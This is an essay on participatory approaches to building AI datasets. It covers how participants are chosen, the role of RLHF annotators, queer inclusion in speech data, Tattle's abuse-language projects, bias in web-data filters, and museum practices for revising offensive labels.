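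The method can't help people who would never volunteer, and the panel may become less balanced as members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) shows that dropout rates differed between groups across 25 assemblies. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes choosing a panel that should stay representative after some members leave.

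Dataset makers face a more basic obstacle, because a random draw needs a list of people to draw from. A city can post letters to its residents, but nobody has a list of everyone who stutters or of every queer person, and compiling one could put people at risk.

### What an annotator can claim

How organisers choose participants affects how much weight those participants' answers should carry. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, explores this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of adjusting a language model to people's preferences. Annotators rank alternative outputs, and developers train a "reward model" to predict these rankings. The developers then adjust the language model to favour outputs that the reward model scores highly. Coyne argues that annotators could be doing any of three jobs, and that developers rarely make clear which.

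Under the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, writing that they were aligning it "to our preferences". When choosing annotators, they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

Under the evidence model, annotators tell designers something the designers don't know. This can be a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or a community's opinion, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Under the authority model, annotators act like a small legislature. They settle a question because of who they are, and designers have a reason to comply even if they think the answer is wrong.

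| Model | Whom to choose | How to check the answers | What annotators can claim if designers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own answers | Nothing; the designers may overrule them |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See whether annotators agree with one another | The designers have a reason to change their minds |
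| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Disagreement is part of the finding, so agreement is a poor test | The designers have misjudged the community |
| Authority | A random or otherwise representative group | Agreement is a poor test here too | The designers should act on the decision anyway |

Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority just by being an annotator. Coyne suggests that a group can acquire authority if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers consent to their authority. The single rater behind each Community Scorer does not meet the first condition. But Coyne also mentions democratic representation as a source of authority, so a project lead might have a mandate from the organisation's members, depending on how the organisation governs itself.

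Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over the people they work for, even though those people hire them and design their task, because governments sometimes create independent agencies and then let them make their own decisions. The comparison is fair, but a law usually protects such agencies' independence. Annotators would need something similar, such as a contract that stops the developer from discarding answers it dislikes.

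Without that protection, a developer can advertise a decision as the community's while still overruling the community in practice. Coyne calls this mismatch "misattribution". It resembles participation-washing, but Coyne adds that responsibility for harm may appear to shift to the annotators. If a model insults disabled people, for instance, its developer could point to the disabled people who rated its training data, even though the developer kept most of the control.

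Coyne recommends different models for different questions. Designers can reasonably decide whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, so annotators can extend the designers' judgement. Judging whether song lyrics are offensive requires evidence about what a community thinks. Coyne would use the authority model for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer, but thinks the decision about whether to answer it needs democratic input.

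These distinctions help in deciding whether to select participants at random or invite particular people. If a panel of 12 has authority, a subgroup that makes up 8 per cent of the community has a fair claim to about one seat. If the panel's job is to identify harms, the subgroup may deserve several seats, because its members may foresee harms that nobody else would notice. Coyne therefore treats diversity as more important than proportional representation when annotators provide evidence about harm.

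### When taking part exposes people

Some people have good reasons not to contribute to a dataset, even if it will represent them badly without their help. Sheppard and colleagues, at the University of Calgary and Meta, give the example of queer speakers. Speech datasets commonly record each speaker's gender. A non-binary speaker who answers truthfully reveals that they belong to the queer community, and someone may recognise their voice.

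The fear of misuse is reasonable, since developers have already tried to build "gaydar" systems that purportedly identify queer people. Trans and non-binary users of voice assistants have told interviewers that they deeply distrust AI developers. But if they stay out of datasets, it is harder to tell how well systems work for them. One comparison of speech recognition systems used Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, which had only 8 to 86 speakers in its "other" gender category, depending on the language. None of the systems worked best for this category, but it had too few speakers for a firm conclusion. Such small numbers also make each speaker easier to identify.

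Sheppard and colleagues propose a framework with four overlapping phases, each with questions for the people making the dataset. It starts with the community. Before anyone has settled what the project is for, organisers ask whom it will serve and who might be left out. If they recruited through Queer in AI, a network of queer AI researchers, they would mostly reach English speakers from richer countries. Sheppard and colleagues suggest approaching queer groups elsewhere in the world, but accept that no project will include every perspective and want project members to state who is missing.

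In the second phase, project formulation, community members decide what to record, who may use it and how to store it. Conversations about queer life could help researchers investigate why some AI systems wrongly flag queer people's language as toxic. They would also contain intimate details, which might deter participants or force the project to delete much of what it had collected. Publishing the recordings could help hostile people target the speakers, although some speakers might find it empowering.

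Outsiders can't safely assume which of these considerations will matter more to a community. Researchers who work on speech and neurological disorders have called for strict security, while people in the StammerTalk community argued for releasing their recordings publicly.

The third phase covers how people take part. They might record their voices, annotate other recordings or help run the project, and they might want payment, authorship or both. A choice of roles could reduce the risk of exposure, since someone who is not openly queer could help design the label scheme without supplying a recording.

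The fourth phase, personal autonomy, concerns which choices belong to the group and which to each individual. The group may need to agree on the kind of speech it will collect, but individuals might choose how the project credits them and whether to withdraw their data. After a decision in one phase, the organisers may have to return to another. For example, choosing a language changes who counts as part of the community, so they may have to ask again who is missing.

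The framework is a proposal that Sheppard and colleagues have not yet used to build a dataset. They describe the conflict between group and individual decisions but give no rule for resolving it. Even StammerTalk, which they call an excellent example of participation, fell short of their ideal because its core team designed the project without the other speakers.

### Tattle's slur list and safety benchmark

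Tattle had to answer many of the same questions for people who face online abuse. Srravya Chandhiramowuli followed its work from April to December 2024, mostly through online meetings and messages, and helped develop one of the datasets. The study covers two projects that recruited and paid people differently.

Tattle worked with four feminist media organisations to expand a list of abusive words and phrases in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. The list has more than 650 entries, and developers can use it to build filters for toxic language. In weekly one-hour online sessions, 8 to 10 contributors talked in small groups, then added and annotated slurs in a shared spreadsheet, recording how severe each slur was, whether people used it casually and what made it harmful. Tattle paid the organisations for their work.

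The other was a set of 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether language models respond safely. MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, funded it as a pilot for its larger safety benchmark. Twenty-three contributors took part in six 90-minute online workshops. They all used Hindi in daily life, and many belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them. The prompts covered two of the benchmark's 12 hazards, hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle chose hate, and the group chose sex-related crimes.

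Contributors could change the questions they were asked. While annotating the slur list, they pointed out that some sexual insults against women also demean sex work as a profession, and suggested adding "profession" to the existing categories, which included caste, religion and class. In the benchmark project, they objected to the term "sex-related crimes" and argued for focusing on sexual violence instead.

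Reading and writing abuse can harm people, so Tattle limited how much of it contributors saw. They could open the documents only during the sessions, which were held at most once a week and lasted no more than 90 minutes. Contributors to the benchmark could also get counselling from a provider trained to work with trauma. They worked in groups so that nobody had to face the material alone. Some preferred talking to typing, so they discussed real cases and stereotypes, and other contributors or Tattle's staff later turned the discussions into prompts.

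Benchmark contributors earned 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual Indian rate for data work. Tattle paid by time because it wanted open-ended discussion more than a large number of prompts. It had paid per item for an earlier dataset of about 8,000 tweets so that annotators could work at their own pace. When the benchmark finished under budget, Tattle divided the remaining money among the contributors, adding 932 rupees per workshop to the original 1,800.

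Most of the contributors interviewed were satisfied with their pay. One, an engineering professor, compared it to a gift or a prize, but acknowledged that people with less money might see it differently. The interviews probably overstate satisfaction with the rate, because people who find the pay too low may never become contributors. A writer and technology policy consultant who had contributed to an earlier project declined to work on the benchmark because the pay was too low. Freelancers and people with permanent jobs also saw the same hourly rate differently.

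### Whether contributors want control

Tattle explored whether contributors should help to govern the datasets, including the terms on which technology companies could use them. Advocates of participation often assume that communities want to control their data, but most of the contributors interviewed thought that such choices were for Tattle, or "the people leading the project", to make. When they did express a view, they leaned towards giving social media companies free access if it might reduce abuse. One contributor instead argued for more independence and control over the data.

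The sample of contributors is small, since the study's 12 interviews also included members of Tattle's team. But the finding is hard to dismiss, because Chandhiramowuli and Tattle were both looking for ways to share control and so had reason to hope for more interest.

Many contributors were reluctant because they considered licensing outside their expertise, and some had more urgent concerns. Tattle's research lead recalled that journalists who had faced physical violence did not see online abuse as their biggest problem, and that one asked why anyone was trying to solve it. Tattle had also brought the contributors together for a limited number of sessions, so they had no lasting organisation through which to make decisions. By contrast, the three disability organisations that wrote licences for their Community Libraries already existed when that project began.

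Low expectations may also have played a part. One contributor admitted that giving the data to the platforms for free was unfair, but called this "the reality that we've always lived in". The contributor felt they had to deal with large technology companies, because the companies would never fix the problem on their own. Someone who reasons like this might choose differently if the companies had to negotiate.

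The Tattle study is good evidence against assuming that people want a say in every decision about their data. Contributors willingly challenged definitions and categories that they could judge from their own experience, but they had much less interest in licensing. The study is weaker evidence against giving people a right to decide, because people with that right can hand a decision to someone they trust. They would need to understand what they were handing over and be able to take it back. Tattle was still looking for a workable arrangement.

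### The work of recruiting people

World Wide Dishes shows how much work is needed before anyone contributes. It collected 765 dishes associated with 106 countries, mainly through a month-long campaign in April 2024. The organisers relied on "community ambassadors", people with close ties to a region who recruited contributors there and helped them take part. The project ran on volunteers, and the organisers had no money to pay contributors.

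Ambassadors found posting on social media brought in fewer entries than they had hoped, so they approached people individually. This worked best with people who already trusted them. One ambassador had spent more than six years organising free AI classes in Lagos, and believed this reassured people that the project would not take advantage of them. The project could draw on the trust these classes had built, though it had not paid for that work.

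The ambassadors also made the project easier to join. They asked for a website that would work on slow mobile networks, and 62 per cent of contributors used a mobile device. They pointed out that people could read the university's long consent form in translation without understanding it, so the organisers wrote a shorter one. When contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo couldn't get online, an ambassador filled in the form for them. Contributors asked for WhatsApp groups, and the team agreed even though this would mix project work with their private messages.

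Local knowledge also revealed gaps that were not visible in the project's national totals. Nigeria had the most entries of any country on the leaderboard, but an ambassador noticed that the Hausa, one of the country's three major ethnic groups, were under-represented. She asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website with others in the community.

The lack of pay probably affected who took part. Some ambassadors became selective about whom they approached because they were asking friends and relatives to work unpaid. Hall and colleagues also worried that they might be exploiting people's wish to see their culture represented. Most contributions came from Africa, and the researchers wondered whether this reflected a tradition of mutual support or a fear of being left out of AI again, but they did not settle the question. Their evidence comes mainly from nine organisers who had also served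 as ambassadors, so contributors' views appear only second-hand.

Hall and colleagues recommend giving ambassadors formal roles and proper support. A researcher whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that projects should pay partner organisations and their staff for coordination, as well as paying participants. These costs make participatory datasets harder to fund. Tattle's bid for the safety benchmark succeeded only as a pilot, and Tattle concluded that funders would probably find its approach too expensive for a larger dataset.

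## Choosing what goes into a dataset

Once a project has found its participants, somebody has to decide which photographs, recordings or texts belong in the dataset. A museum curator who is offered an old bus conductor's uniform can check it against the museum's collection policy before accepting it. Developers of large language models usually download a huge number of web pages first, then run software that removes the ones they don't want.

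A museum acquires an object, such as a uniform, only if someone makes a case for it, whereas a web page stays in a dataset unless it breaks a rule. Nobody decides that a particular page belongs in the dataset, so nobody has an occasion to ask its author about including it.

### How a quality filter works

Raw web downloads are full of menus, spam and repeated text, so developers have to filter them. One popular kind of filter uses a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. Developers choose reference texts that they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, and train the classifier to tell these apart from ordinary web pages. The classifier then gives each new page a score, which is higher the more the page resembles the reference texts. Developers keep only the pages that score at or above a threshold they choose.

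The score measures resemblance, not truth or usefulness. If a blind farmer in Kenya posted advice on sorting seed by touch, in a mixture of English and Swahili, the post would probably score lower than an encyclopaedia-style article on blindness by someone who had never met a blind farmer. In *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) argue that developers who use such filters are implicitly deciding whose language to include. They cite research showing that the filters systematically select against writing by people from "poorer, less educated, rural areas".

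A filter can greatly shrink a group's share of the data without excluding the group entirely. Suppose people from one region wrote 10 per cent of the downloaded pages, and the filter keeps 20 per cent of their pages but 60 per cent of everyone else's. Their share of the finished dataset is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.54), or about 3.6 per cent. Lowering the threshold would let in more of their pages, but also more spam. Adding good writing from the region to the reference texts might work better, and people who live there could choose it.

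Word lists can do similar damage. The makers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad words". A later investigation found that the filter was not effective at removing harmful language and that it disproportionately removed pages that mentioned sexual minorities and pages in African American or Hispanic-aligned English. The filter treats a word as equally harmful wherever it occurs, but a support group for gay teenagers may need some of the same words as the people who abuse them.

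Desai and colleagues compared how the makers of four prominent pretraining datasets handled these choices:

| Dataset and makers | How they judged quality | What they did about offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| WebText (OpenAI) | Kept pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3 | Filtered with a blocklist |
| The Pile (EleutherAI) | Cleaned web pages with an off-the-shelf tool and left other sources unfiltered | Mostly documented it instead of removing it |
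| ROOTS (BigScience, a workshop of over 1,000 researchers) | Wrote rules to remove repetitive text, search-engine bait and page code | Removed documents with a high proportion of flagged terms |
| Dolma (Allen Institute for AI) | Wrote rules, some of them borrowed from earlier datasets | Used different classifiers and rules for different sources |

Reddit's users in effect selected the content of WebText, which OpenAI used to train GPT-2, but they were voting on links rather than on what a language model should learn. The residents on Rotterdam's collection committee, by contrast, knew they were building a collection. Three of the four datasets are also only in English, which excluded most of the world's languages before any filter ran.

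### Pretraining data as an archive

Desai and colleagues compare pretraining datasets to archives because both hold cultural material that other people will use to produce knowledge. Historians who wanted to write about marginalised groups often found little about them in the archives, gaps that archival scholars call "silences". A filter that removes rural writing from a dataset creates a similar gap. This gap is probably harder to notice, because someone reading an archived letter can ask who wrote it and what is missing from the file, while someone using a language model usually sees only newly generated text.

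The choices can also last a long time. C4 comes from a copy of the web made in April 2019, and people have duplicated it so often that it is unlikely to disappear. A dataset like this may hold the only surviving copy of a page its author has since edited or deleted. Developers also reuse datasets for purposes their makers never considered. Academic researchers created BookCorpus for a model that measured how similar sentences were, and Google later used it to help train BERT, an influential language model. A collection policy would have given Google's researchers a stated purpose to compare with their own, though it wouldn't have prevented the reuse.

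Desai and colleagues want dataset makers to document why they excluded material as well as what they included. They also suggest that members of affected communities help define criteria such as "toxic" and "low quality", which engineers would turn into measures that software could apply to a very large collection. Archivists do something similar when a collection is too big or expensive for the community to appraise item by item.

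This is the most practical proposal for giving communities some say over web data, though Desai and colleagues do not test it. People would make the decision they understand best and leave the repetitive work to software. But engineers would still have to turn a nuanced definition into a score and choose the threshold, so a community would need to see examples of what the filter kept and removed to judge whether it matched their definition. Desai and colleagues warn that careless use of participation would add to the burdens of already marginalised groups.

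### Twenty-five datasets against a curator's standard

Makers of smaller datasets can choose their contents more carefully. Data curators, who manage research data for future use, use written policies much like a museum's. An appraisal policy guides how they decide what to keep, and a schedule sets when they will reconsider those decisions. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) examined how far machine learning datasets met comparable standards.

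They wrote a rubric with 19 dimensions in five groups. These cover the dataset's purpose and plan; ethics and the makers' awareness of their own perspective; collection, processing and annotation; the quality of the data; and whether other people can find, access, combine and reuse it. Each dimension has a minimum standard, which a dataset passes or fails, and a standard of excellence, which it meets fully, partly or not at all. For data collection, for instance, the rubric suggests that makers settle their criteria for choosing sources before collecting.

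Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the rubric to 25 randomly selected datasets published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six had no context document, the standard form in which makers describe a dataset's contents and origins. Some makers of the other 19 had modified the form in ways that left out essential details, and some of the information was ambiguous or impossible to verify. Makers often acknowledged their dataset's limitations without discussing its authenticity (whether the data is what it claims to be) or its integrity (whether it is complete and unaltered). Because NeurIPS is selective, datasets that developers simply post online may well be worse documented.

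Agreement between the raters ranged from 0.45 to 0.89 across the datasets, where 1 would be perfect. Disagreements fell from 32 per cent of ratings in the training round to 7 per cent in the last. Bhardwaj and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the rubric had improved or because the raters had become used to it.

Raters disagreed partly because some words mean different things in the two fields. To a curator, data is reliable if it can stand for the facts it describes. One rater gave a dataset full marks for reliability because it had a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan, which is closer to what an engineer means by the word. Raters also disagreed about how much ethical discussion was enough, how much technical detail they should check, and which stages of a dataset's history its makers had to document.

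The study gives good evidence that even published datasets often lack the records a curator would expect. It can't show that the selection was poor, because the rubric assesses documentation, and how much a maker writes down may not reflect how carefully they chose the data. The rubric covers consent under ethics, but none of its 19 dimensions is specifically about participation, so a dataset could score well even if the people it describes had no say in it.

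### How three organisations filled their libraries

The three disability organisations that made Community Libraries chose almost everything by hand. Each project lead spent three days a week on the work for about three months, including training, interviews and visits to members. That comes to roughly 40 working days for 400 photographs. At the same rate, a million photographs would take about 100,000 working days.

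After picking their first ten or so pictures, the leads designed an imaginary magazine about their community. Thieme and colleagues asked for a cover and five feature pages, each with one main picture and three supporting ones. In early trials, people had answered questions about representation with abstract words such as "independence", which didn't explain what a picture should show. Because pages were limited, the leads had to decide which themes mattered most and what each would look like. All three leads included work as a theme, but the lead for the American dwarfism organisation wanted to show people doing ordinary jobs, while the lead for Kenyans of short stature emphasised professional success and leadership.

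Because of the magazine, the leads also considered how outsiders would see a picture. The American lead had chosen a picture of entertainers with dwarfism on a stage. She recropped it to include the audience, who were also members of the community, so that it showed people enjoying themselves together instead of performing for strangers.

Next, the leads consulted their members, each in their own way:

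| Organisation | Size | Whom the lead consulted | Who was missing | Changes to the themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | Over 3,000 learners | 16 people from Nairobi, at a full-day workshop | Rural members, younger children and students | High |
| Short stature, Kenya | Over 600 members | 57 people, in individual and group interviews | Elderly members | Medium |
| Dwarfism, United States | Over 7,500 members | 5 board members, then 18 board members and committee chairs | LGBTQ members, the inclusion director and the young adults coordinator | Low |

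The American organisation consulted only people who already held positions in it, and its themes changed least. This may be because its lead had understood the members well from the start, or because board members and committee chairs tend to see the organisation in the same way, but three cases are too few to tell.

Participants in the Nairobi workshop disagreed about whether to include pictures of blind people in rural areas. Some feared the pictures would reinforce stereotypes, but they also recognised that leaving them out would marginalise rural members. The lead proposed asking the rural members. According to *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, he went on field trips to urban and rural schools and colleges and consulted more than 50 people about the photographs. On his rural visits he met many farmers with vision impairments and added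 farming to the library, admitting that "we assumed visually impaired people didn't farm". As in the second year of Collecting Birmingham, the collection changed because someone visited the people it had left out.

The leads gathered the 400 photographs from members' donations, existing archives and new photography. Donations tended to be individual portraits, while visits produced more group pictures, which raised the question of who could consent. Members of the Kenyan vision-impairment organisation agreed to leave out pictures that included strangers and to ask permission from people they knew. The American lead avoided needing parents' permission by asking adults to donate photographs from their own childhoods.

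The researchers' requirement for balanced themes was harder to meet. The Kenyan vision-impairment library ended up with only 13 pictures of farming and 7 of people working in the digital economy. The American organisation chose three themes instead of five. Its lead also had to represent around 400 types of dwarfism, so dividing the library equally among them would have left room for one photograph of each. Equal numbers may help train a model, but they do not always match what a community considers important.

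A photograph from the Kenyan vision-impairment library shows a blind shop owner arranging goods with a sighted assistant. The lead wrote that the orderly arrangement helped the owner remember and manage her stock with minimal support. GPT-4o's prompt included her "effective organizational skills" but not her memory. The lead's labelled boxes also served as tags and supplied details such as the two beauty products in the owner's hands. The researchers added the tags and the country to the prompt before generating new images.

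The leads seem to have made all the final decisions about each dataset's content, but they did not fully control its structure. Although Choksi and colleagues describe them as responsible for all final decisions about both, Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that their own templates steered how the leads defined good representation. The American lead could reduce the number of themes, but a library organised around a few long personal histories, for example, would have been difficult to fit into the software.

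Ottobock, a German manufacturer of prosthetic limbs, has since used the same method. In Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses*, an Ottobock executive says that the company formed a group of people with limb differences to choose and annotate the pictures, and that they keep editorial authority. Branding in Asia's *Community-Built Image Libraries to Improve AI Representation* reports that the project produced two datasets, one for upper and one for lower limbs. But Ottobock isn't a membership organisation, and it sells the devices that many of the pictures may show. A group it convenes might give too little attention to people who prefer not to wear a prosthesis.

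### When speakers set the agenda

The disability organisations chose their pictures after Microsoft's researchers had chosen the problem. In Masakhane, a grassroots research community for African languages, speakers choose both the problem and the data. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate et al., 2020) describes how Masakhane's participants, some with no formal training in the field, built translation datasets and benchmarks for more than 30 African languages.

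Setting the agenda matters because it determines which datasets exist. A company might see little profit in a translation system for a language with few speakers, but its speakers may have good reasons to want one.

### Queer voices and the cost of speed

Speech datasets show that an open invitation to contribute can attract few or no speakers from some groups. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, audited six English-language datasets that developers might use to compare how well speech systems work for different groups. They could examine only gender identity, because speech datasets rarely record sexual orientation. In each dataset, between zero and 1.4 per cent of speakers were recorded as transgender or non-binary, or described themselves in similar terms.

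Common Voice, the largest of the six, accepts recordings from anyone with a microphone and an internet connection. None of its 94,911 speakers had chosen the label "transgender" or "non-binary", though some may well be queer and have kept it private. An earlier release offered the category "other" instead, and a few speakers chose it. The Edinburgh accents dataset had 122 speakers, so its 0.8 per cent is one person.

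Meta collected recordings from non-binary people for Fairspeech, a dataset for testing whether speech recognition is fair, but left them out because there were too few to report reliable results. This was a defensible way to avoid a misleading statistic, but it also meant that nobody could use the dataset to look for problems affecting non-binary speakers. Meta could have kept the recordings and warned users not to calculate an error rate from so few.

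Sheppard and colleagues describe a tension between efficiency and engagement, since crowdsourcing produces many recordings quickly, while building trust and learning what a community needs is slow. For comparison, they examined two speech-science datasets made by researchers from the queer community, who recruited through social media and word of mouth. One has 14 speakers, all outside the gender binary, and the other has 20, of whom 45 per cent count as queer in the audit. Both projects went through ethics review. Among the other six datasets, only the Edinburgh dataset's makers reported doing so.

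The two community datasets contain about 23 queer speakers between them, while Casual Conversations v2, for which Meta paid around 5,567 people, contains about 80. Meta's dataset would be more useful to a developer who needs enough voices to measure an error rate. But its size is not evidence that those speakers had any say in what the project recorded or why. In the community datasets, participants described their gender in their own words, and one of the two, the MAGES corpus, is released only to people who have first met with its maker.

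The community datasets were built for research and voice coaching, so we can't tell from the audit how many people the same approach would recruit with Meta's budget. Sheppard and colleagues argue convincingly that openness alone does not produce inclusion, but they have less evidence that engagement has to remain small.

### What dataset makers could adopt now

Most parts of a museum's collection policy would cost dataset makers little compared with collecting the data. The policy would look different for a community dataset of a few hundred items and for a filtered copy of the web:

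| Part of the policy | Community dataset | Web-scale dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | State whom the dataset should represent and what it will leave out | Name the languages, dates and kinds of site it covers |
| Selection criteria | Agree them with the community before collecting | Publish the reference texts, threshold and word lists |
| Record of decisions | Note why items went in or stayed out | Report how much the filter removed from each language or dialect |
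| Known gaps | List the groups that did not take part | Check whose writing the filter removes most often |
| Reappraisal | Set a date to review the contents with the community | Repeat the checks whenever the filter changes |

A curator's judgement of each item won't transfer to web-scale data. A developer can still have people examine a sample of the pages that score near the threshold, where a small change in the score decides whether a page stays.

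*The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (Lee, 2022) is designed for institutions whose collections become training data. Its four parts contain questions about the collection, the model, the organisation, and matters such as copyright, privacy and maintenance. Lee asks project teams to consider whether they need machine learning at all, and to record after launch which audiences they reached.

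The checklist also covers decisions that other people made long before the project began. Lee had worked on Newspaper Navigator, which extracted pictures from 16 million pages of historic American newspapers. Libraries had photographed the newspapers onto microfilm, which can darken dark skin until the features disappear. Four of the digitised pages carried the same photograph of the Black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, but the copies were so distorted that an image model failed to match them. A dataset maker who recorded only where the pages came from would have missed this distortion.

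Lee refined the checklist by applying it to five existing projects, including Newspaper Navigator, and asking colleagues for comments. This shows that the questions fit varied projects, but not whether answering them changes what a team collects. It may not, because makers can complete a form and still omit the important details, as the rubric's 25 datasets suggest.

### What a community can refuse

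A community has the most power to refuse before data collection begins. The disability organisations could have declined the project, and individual members could withhold their photographs. Once the work began, the leads could reject a picture, theme or term. One lead preferred "people of short stature" and another "people with dwarfism", and each library used the term its lead preferred.

Refusing the project's basic terms was harder. The first three organisations' contracts specified open release, so keeping a whole library private would have meant renegotiating or breaking the contract. Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge* nonetheless describes the organisations as owners of their libraries, who decide whether and how to share them.

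People whose words or pictures are already on the web have much less opportunity to refuse, because developers rarely ask them. The makers of Dolma invite people to request the removal of their personal information, but people can only do this if they know that the dataset contains it. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, though the person in a photograph often doesn't own the website. A community also can't keep other people's pictures of it out of a dataset by withholding its own. If the Kenyan organisation had refused to build a library, developers scraping the web would still have found the stereotypical pictures that its lead wanted to counter.

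## Deciding categories and labels

Once a picture is in a dataset, somebody has to describe it. Museums regret some of the descriptions they have written, and they have been writing them for much longer than dataset makers have.

Around 1906 the Dutch painter Simon Maris painted a Black girl of about twelve, who sits in an armchair in a sumptuous dress and holds a fan. The painting belongs to the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Maris made several versions, and Lambrechts, in *From Young Woman with a Fan to Isabella*, traced what people have called them:

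| Year | Who named the picture | Title or description |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Maris, writing to an art dealer about a sketch | "Isabella (negress)" |
| 1908 | A dealer, exhibiting this version or another | "Little Negress" |
| 1916 | An exhibition at Amsterdam's Stedelijk Museum | "Portrait" |
| 1922 | The Rijksmuseum's annual report | "Indian type; Oriental girl sitting in an armchair" |
| 1976 | The Rijksmuseum's catalogue | "Little Negress" |
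| 2015 | The Rijksmuseum | "Young Woman with a Fan" |
| 2020 | The Rijksmuseum | "Isabella" |

The 1976 title set off a public debate in 2015. The museum responded by forming a group of staff from several departments. According to the Rijksmuseum's *Terminology*, the group consults curators and asks interest groups for advice. It gave the painting a neutral title while a search for the girl's name began. Lambrechts argues that the old title had reduced her to a racial type. But the neutral title was inaccurate too, since it described a child of about twelve as a young woman.

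Her name turned up in Maris's family archives, in the letter to the dealer, in the captions to two photographs and in a note about a sitting on a Wednesday. Lambrechts did not find a surname, so she could not look the girl up in the city's population registers. The Rijksmuseum's *What is the true identity of the girl in this painting* says that Maris may have made up the first name, "Isabella", or that the girl may have used an alias, as many models did.

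The museum keeps every old title in its records, so later readers can follow the changes and question them. The Museums Association's *Should museums update offensive object titles* (2016) reported that staff had revised about 200 of 220,000 online descriptions by that January, far fewer than the controversy might suggest. They had updated the gallery labels, about 8,000 in total, before the museum reopened in 2013. This process is consultation in Arnstein's terms, because interest groups only advise the staff who make the decisions.

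### A glossary of contested words

The National Museum of World Cultures, which brings together several Dutch ethnographic museums, wrote a guide for its own staff and published it in 2018 as *Words Matter*. Outsiders had pressed it to change. In 2015 an activist collective called Decolonize the Museum gathered the reactions of more than fifty people to the exhibits at one of its museums, the Tropenmuseum. One objection was to a text that described the arrival of Dutch colonists in the East Indies as an "encounter".

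Each glossary entry gives a word's history, explains why people object to it and suggests what to write instead. For "Berber" the suggestion is "Amazigh", which more and more of the people concerned use, though many still call themselves Berber. For "barbarian" in a historical text, the guide recommends keeping the word in quotation marks. The museum's director, Stijn Schoonderwoerd, writes that the list will never be complete and that it does not divide words into good and bad.

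The guide usually advises museums to adopt the terms that people accept for themselves, but people in the same group may disagree. Indigenous organisations in Suriname prefer "Inheemsen" (Indigenous people) because "Indianen" (Indians) has colonial associations, but many Indigenous people there insist on "Indianen" and use it with pride. The guide tells museums to choose the formal, respectful term and recognise that some words are only for members of the group. This is a sensible default for an outsider, but it favours the organisations' view over that of many of the people they represent. The two organisations for people with dwarfism avoided the problem because each wrote the terms for its own Community Library.

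Cultural AI's *Words Matter* turns the guide into data that software can search. It links 75 English and 83 Dutch terms to explanations, alternatives, and entries in other databases, including WordNet, the database of English words from which the makers of ImageNet took their categories. A dataset maker could check a label scheme against these terms before annotation starts, although a match would only show that a word needs discussion.

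### Two texts beside one painting

A museum can sometimes present several descriptions of a work instead of choosing one. For an exhibition called *Scenes of New York City*, the New-York Historical Society displayed works of art with texts by New Yorkers who had a connection to the subject. A painting by Gifford Beal shows a horse-carriage driver in a top hat. The curator's text introduced the painter and touched on the history of carriage tours in Central Park. A driver who works in the park wrote about spring there and the memories the painting brought back. The New York Historical's *New York, New York* describes the museum's later use of this approach.

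Neither the curators' text nor the drivers' text corrects the other, and visitors can see who wrote each one. Huang and Liem suggest that dataset makers could keep this information by storing each description of an item separately and linking it to its source, instead of pooling the descriptions as tags. A developer could then train a model on the curators' descriptions, the drivers' or both, and would have to state which. This preserves the disagreement, but whoever trains the model still chooses which descriptions to use.

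### Harmful terms in European catalogues

A museum with a few hundred thousand records can revise them case by case, but Europeana, a website that gathers records from museums, archives and libraries across Europe, has far too many for that. DE-BIAS, an EU-funded project that ran from 2023 to 2024, built software to find contentious words in Europeana's records. *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (2025) describes a vocabulary of 687 terms in five languages, which the project used to process 7.9 million records.

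The software looks for these terms in a record, and a language model then checks whether each one it finds has its contentious meaning there. On Europeana's website, a visitor who clicks on a flagged word sees an explanation of its history. The record keeps its original wording. DE-BIAS's *Bias types and patterns* (2024) explicitly favors adding context over removing terms.

Community members helped write the vocabulary in 12 sessions with more than 60 paid participants. *Community Interactions* (Beirigo and Groot, 2024) describes a workshop that the German film institute DFF held at a conference mainly for Jewish professionals in audiovisual heritage. The participants argued about Yiddish-derived words such as "Mischpoke" (family) and "mauscheln". Some found them discriminatory when Germans use them, while others thought they enriched the language. The project added the words to the vocabulary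 with a description of the dispute, and a later group concluded that their meaning depended on context. An annotator limited to the labels "antisemitic" and "not antisemitic" could not have recorded that conclusion.

Participants could not agree about "Mädel", an ordinary German word for a girl that the Nazis had used in the name of their girls' organisation. Flagging it would also produce many false alarms. In discussing film-makers' biographies, participants objected to saying that someone had "died" in a concentration camp when the Nazis had murdered them. They found it harder to decide whether a biography should identify a film-maker as Jewish at all, since many film-makers had not considered this important until the Nazis forced it on them. As a compromise, they agreed to revise the biographies of the dead and leave those of the living alone.

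Other groups opposed softening the language. Participants in an online session for LGBTQ people in Italy argued that harsh words are evidence of past discrimination and of the people who resisted it. Staff at London's Victoria and Albert Museum pointed out that "queer" was an insult in Britain before people reclaimed it, whereas it entered Italian only recently, with a positive meaning. A label scheme that is harmless in one language could therefore be misleading when translated.

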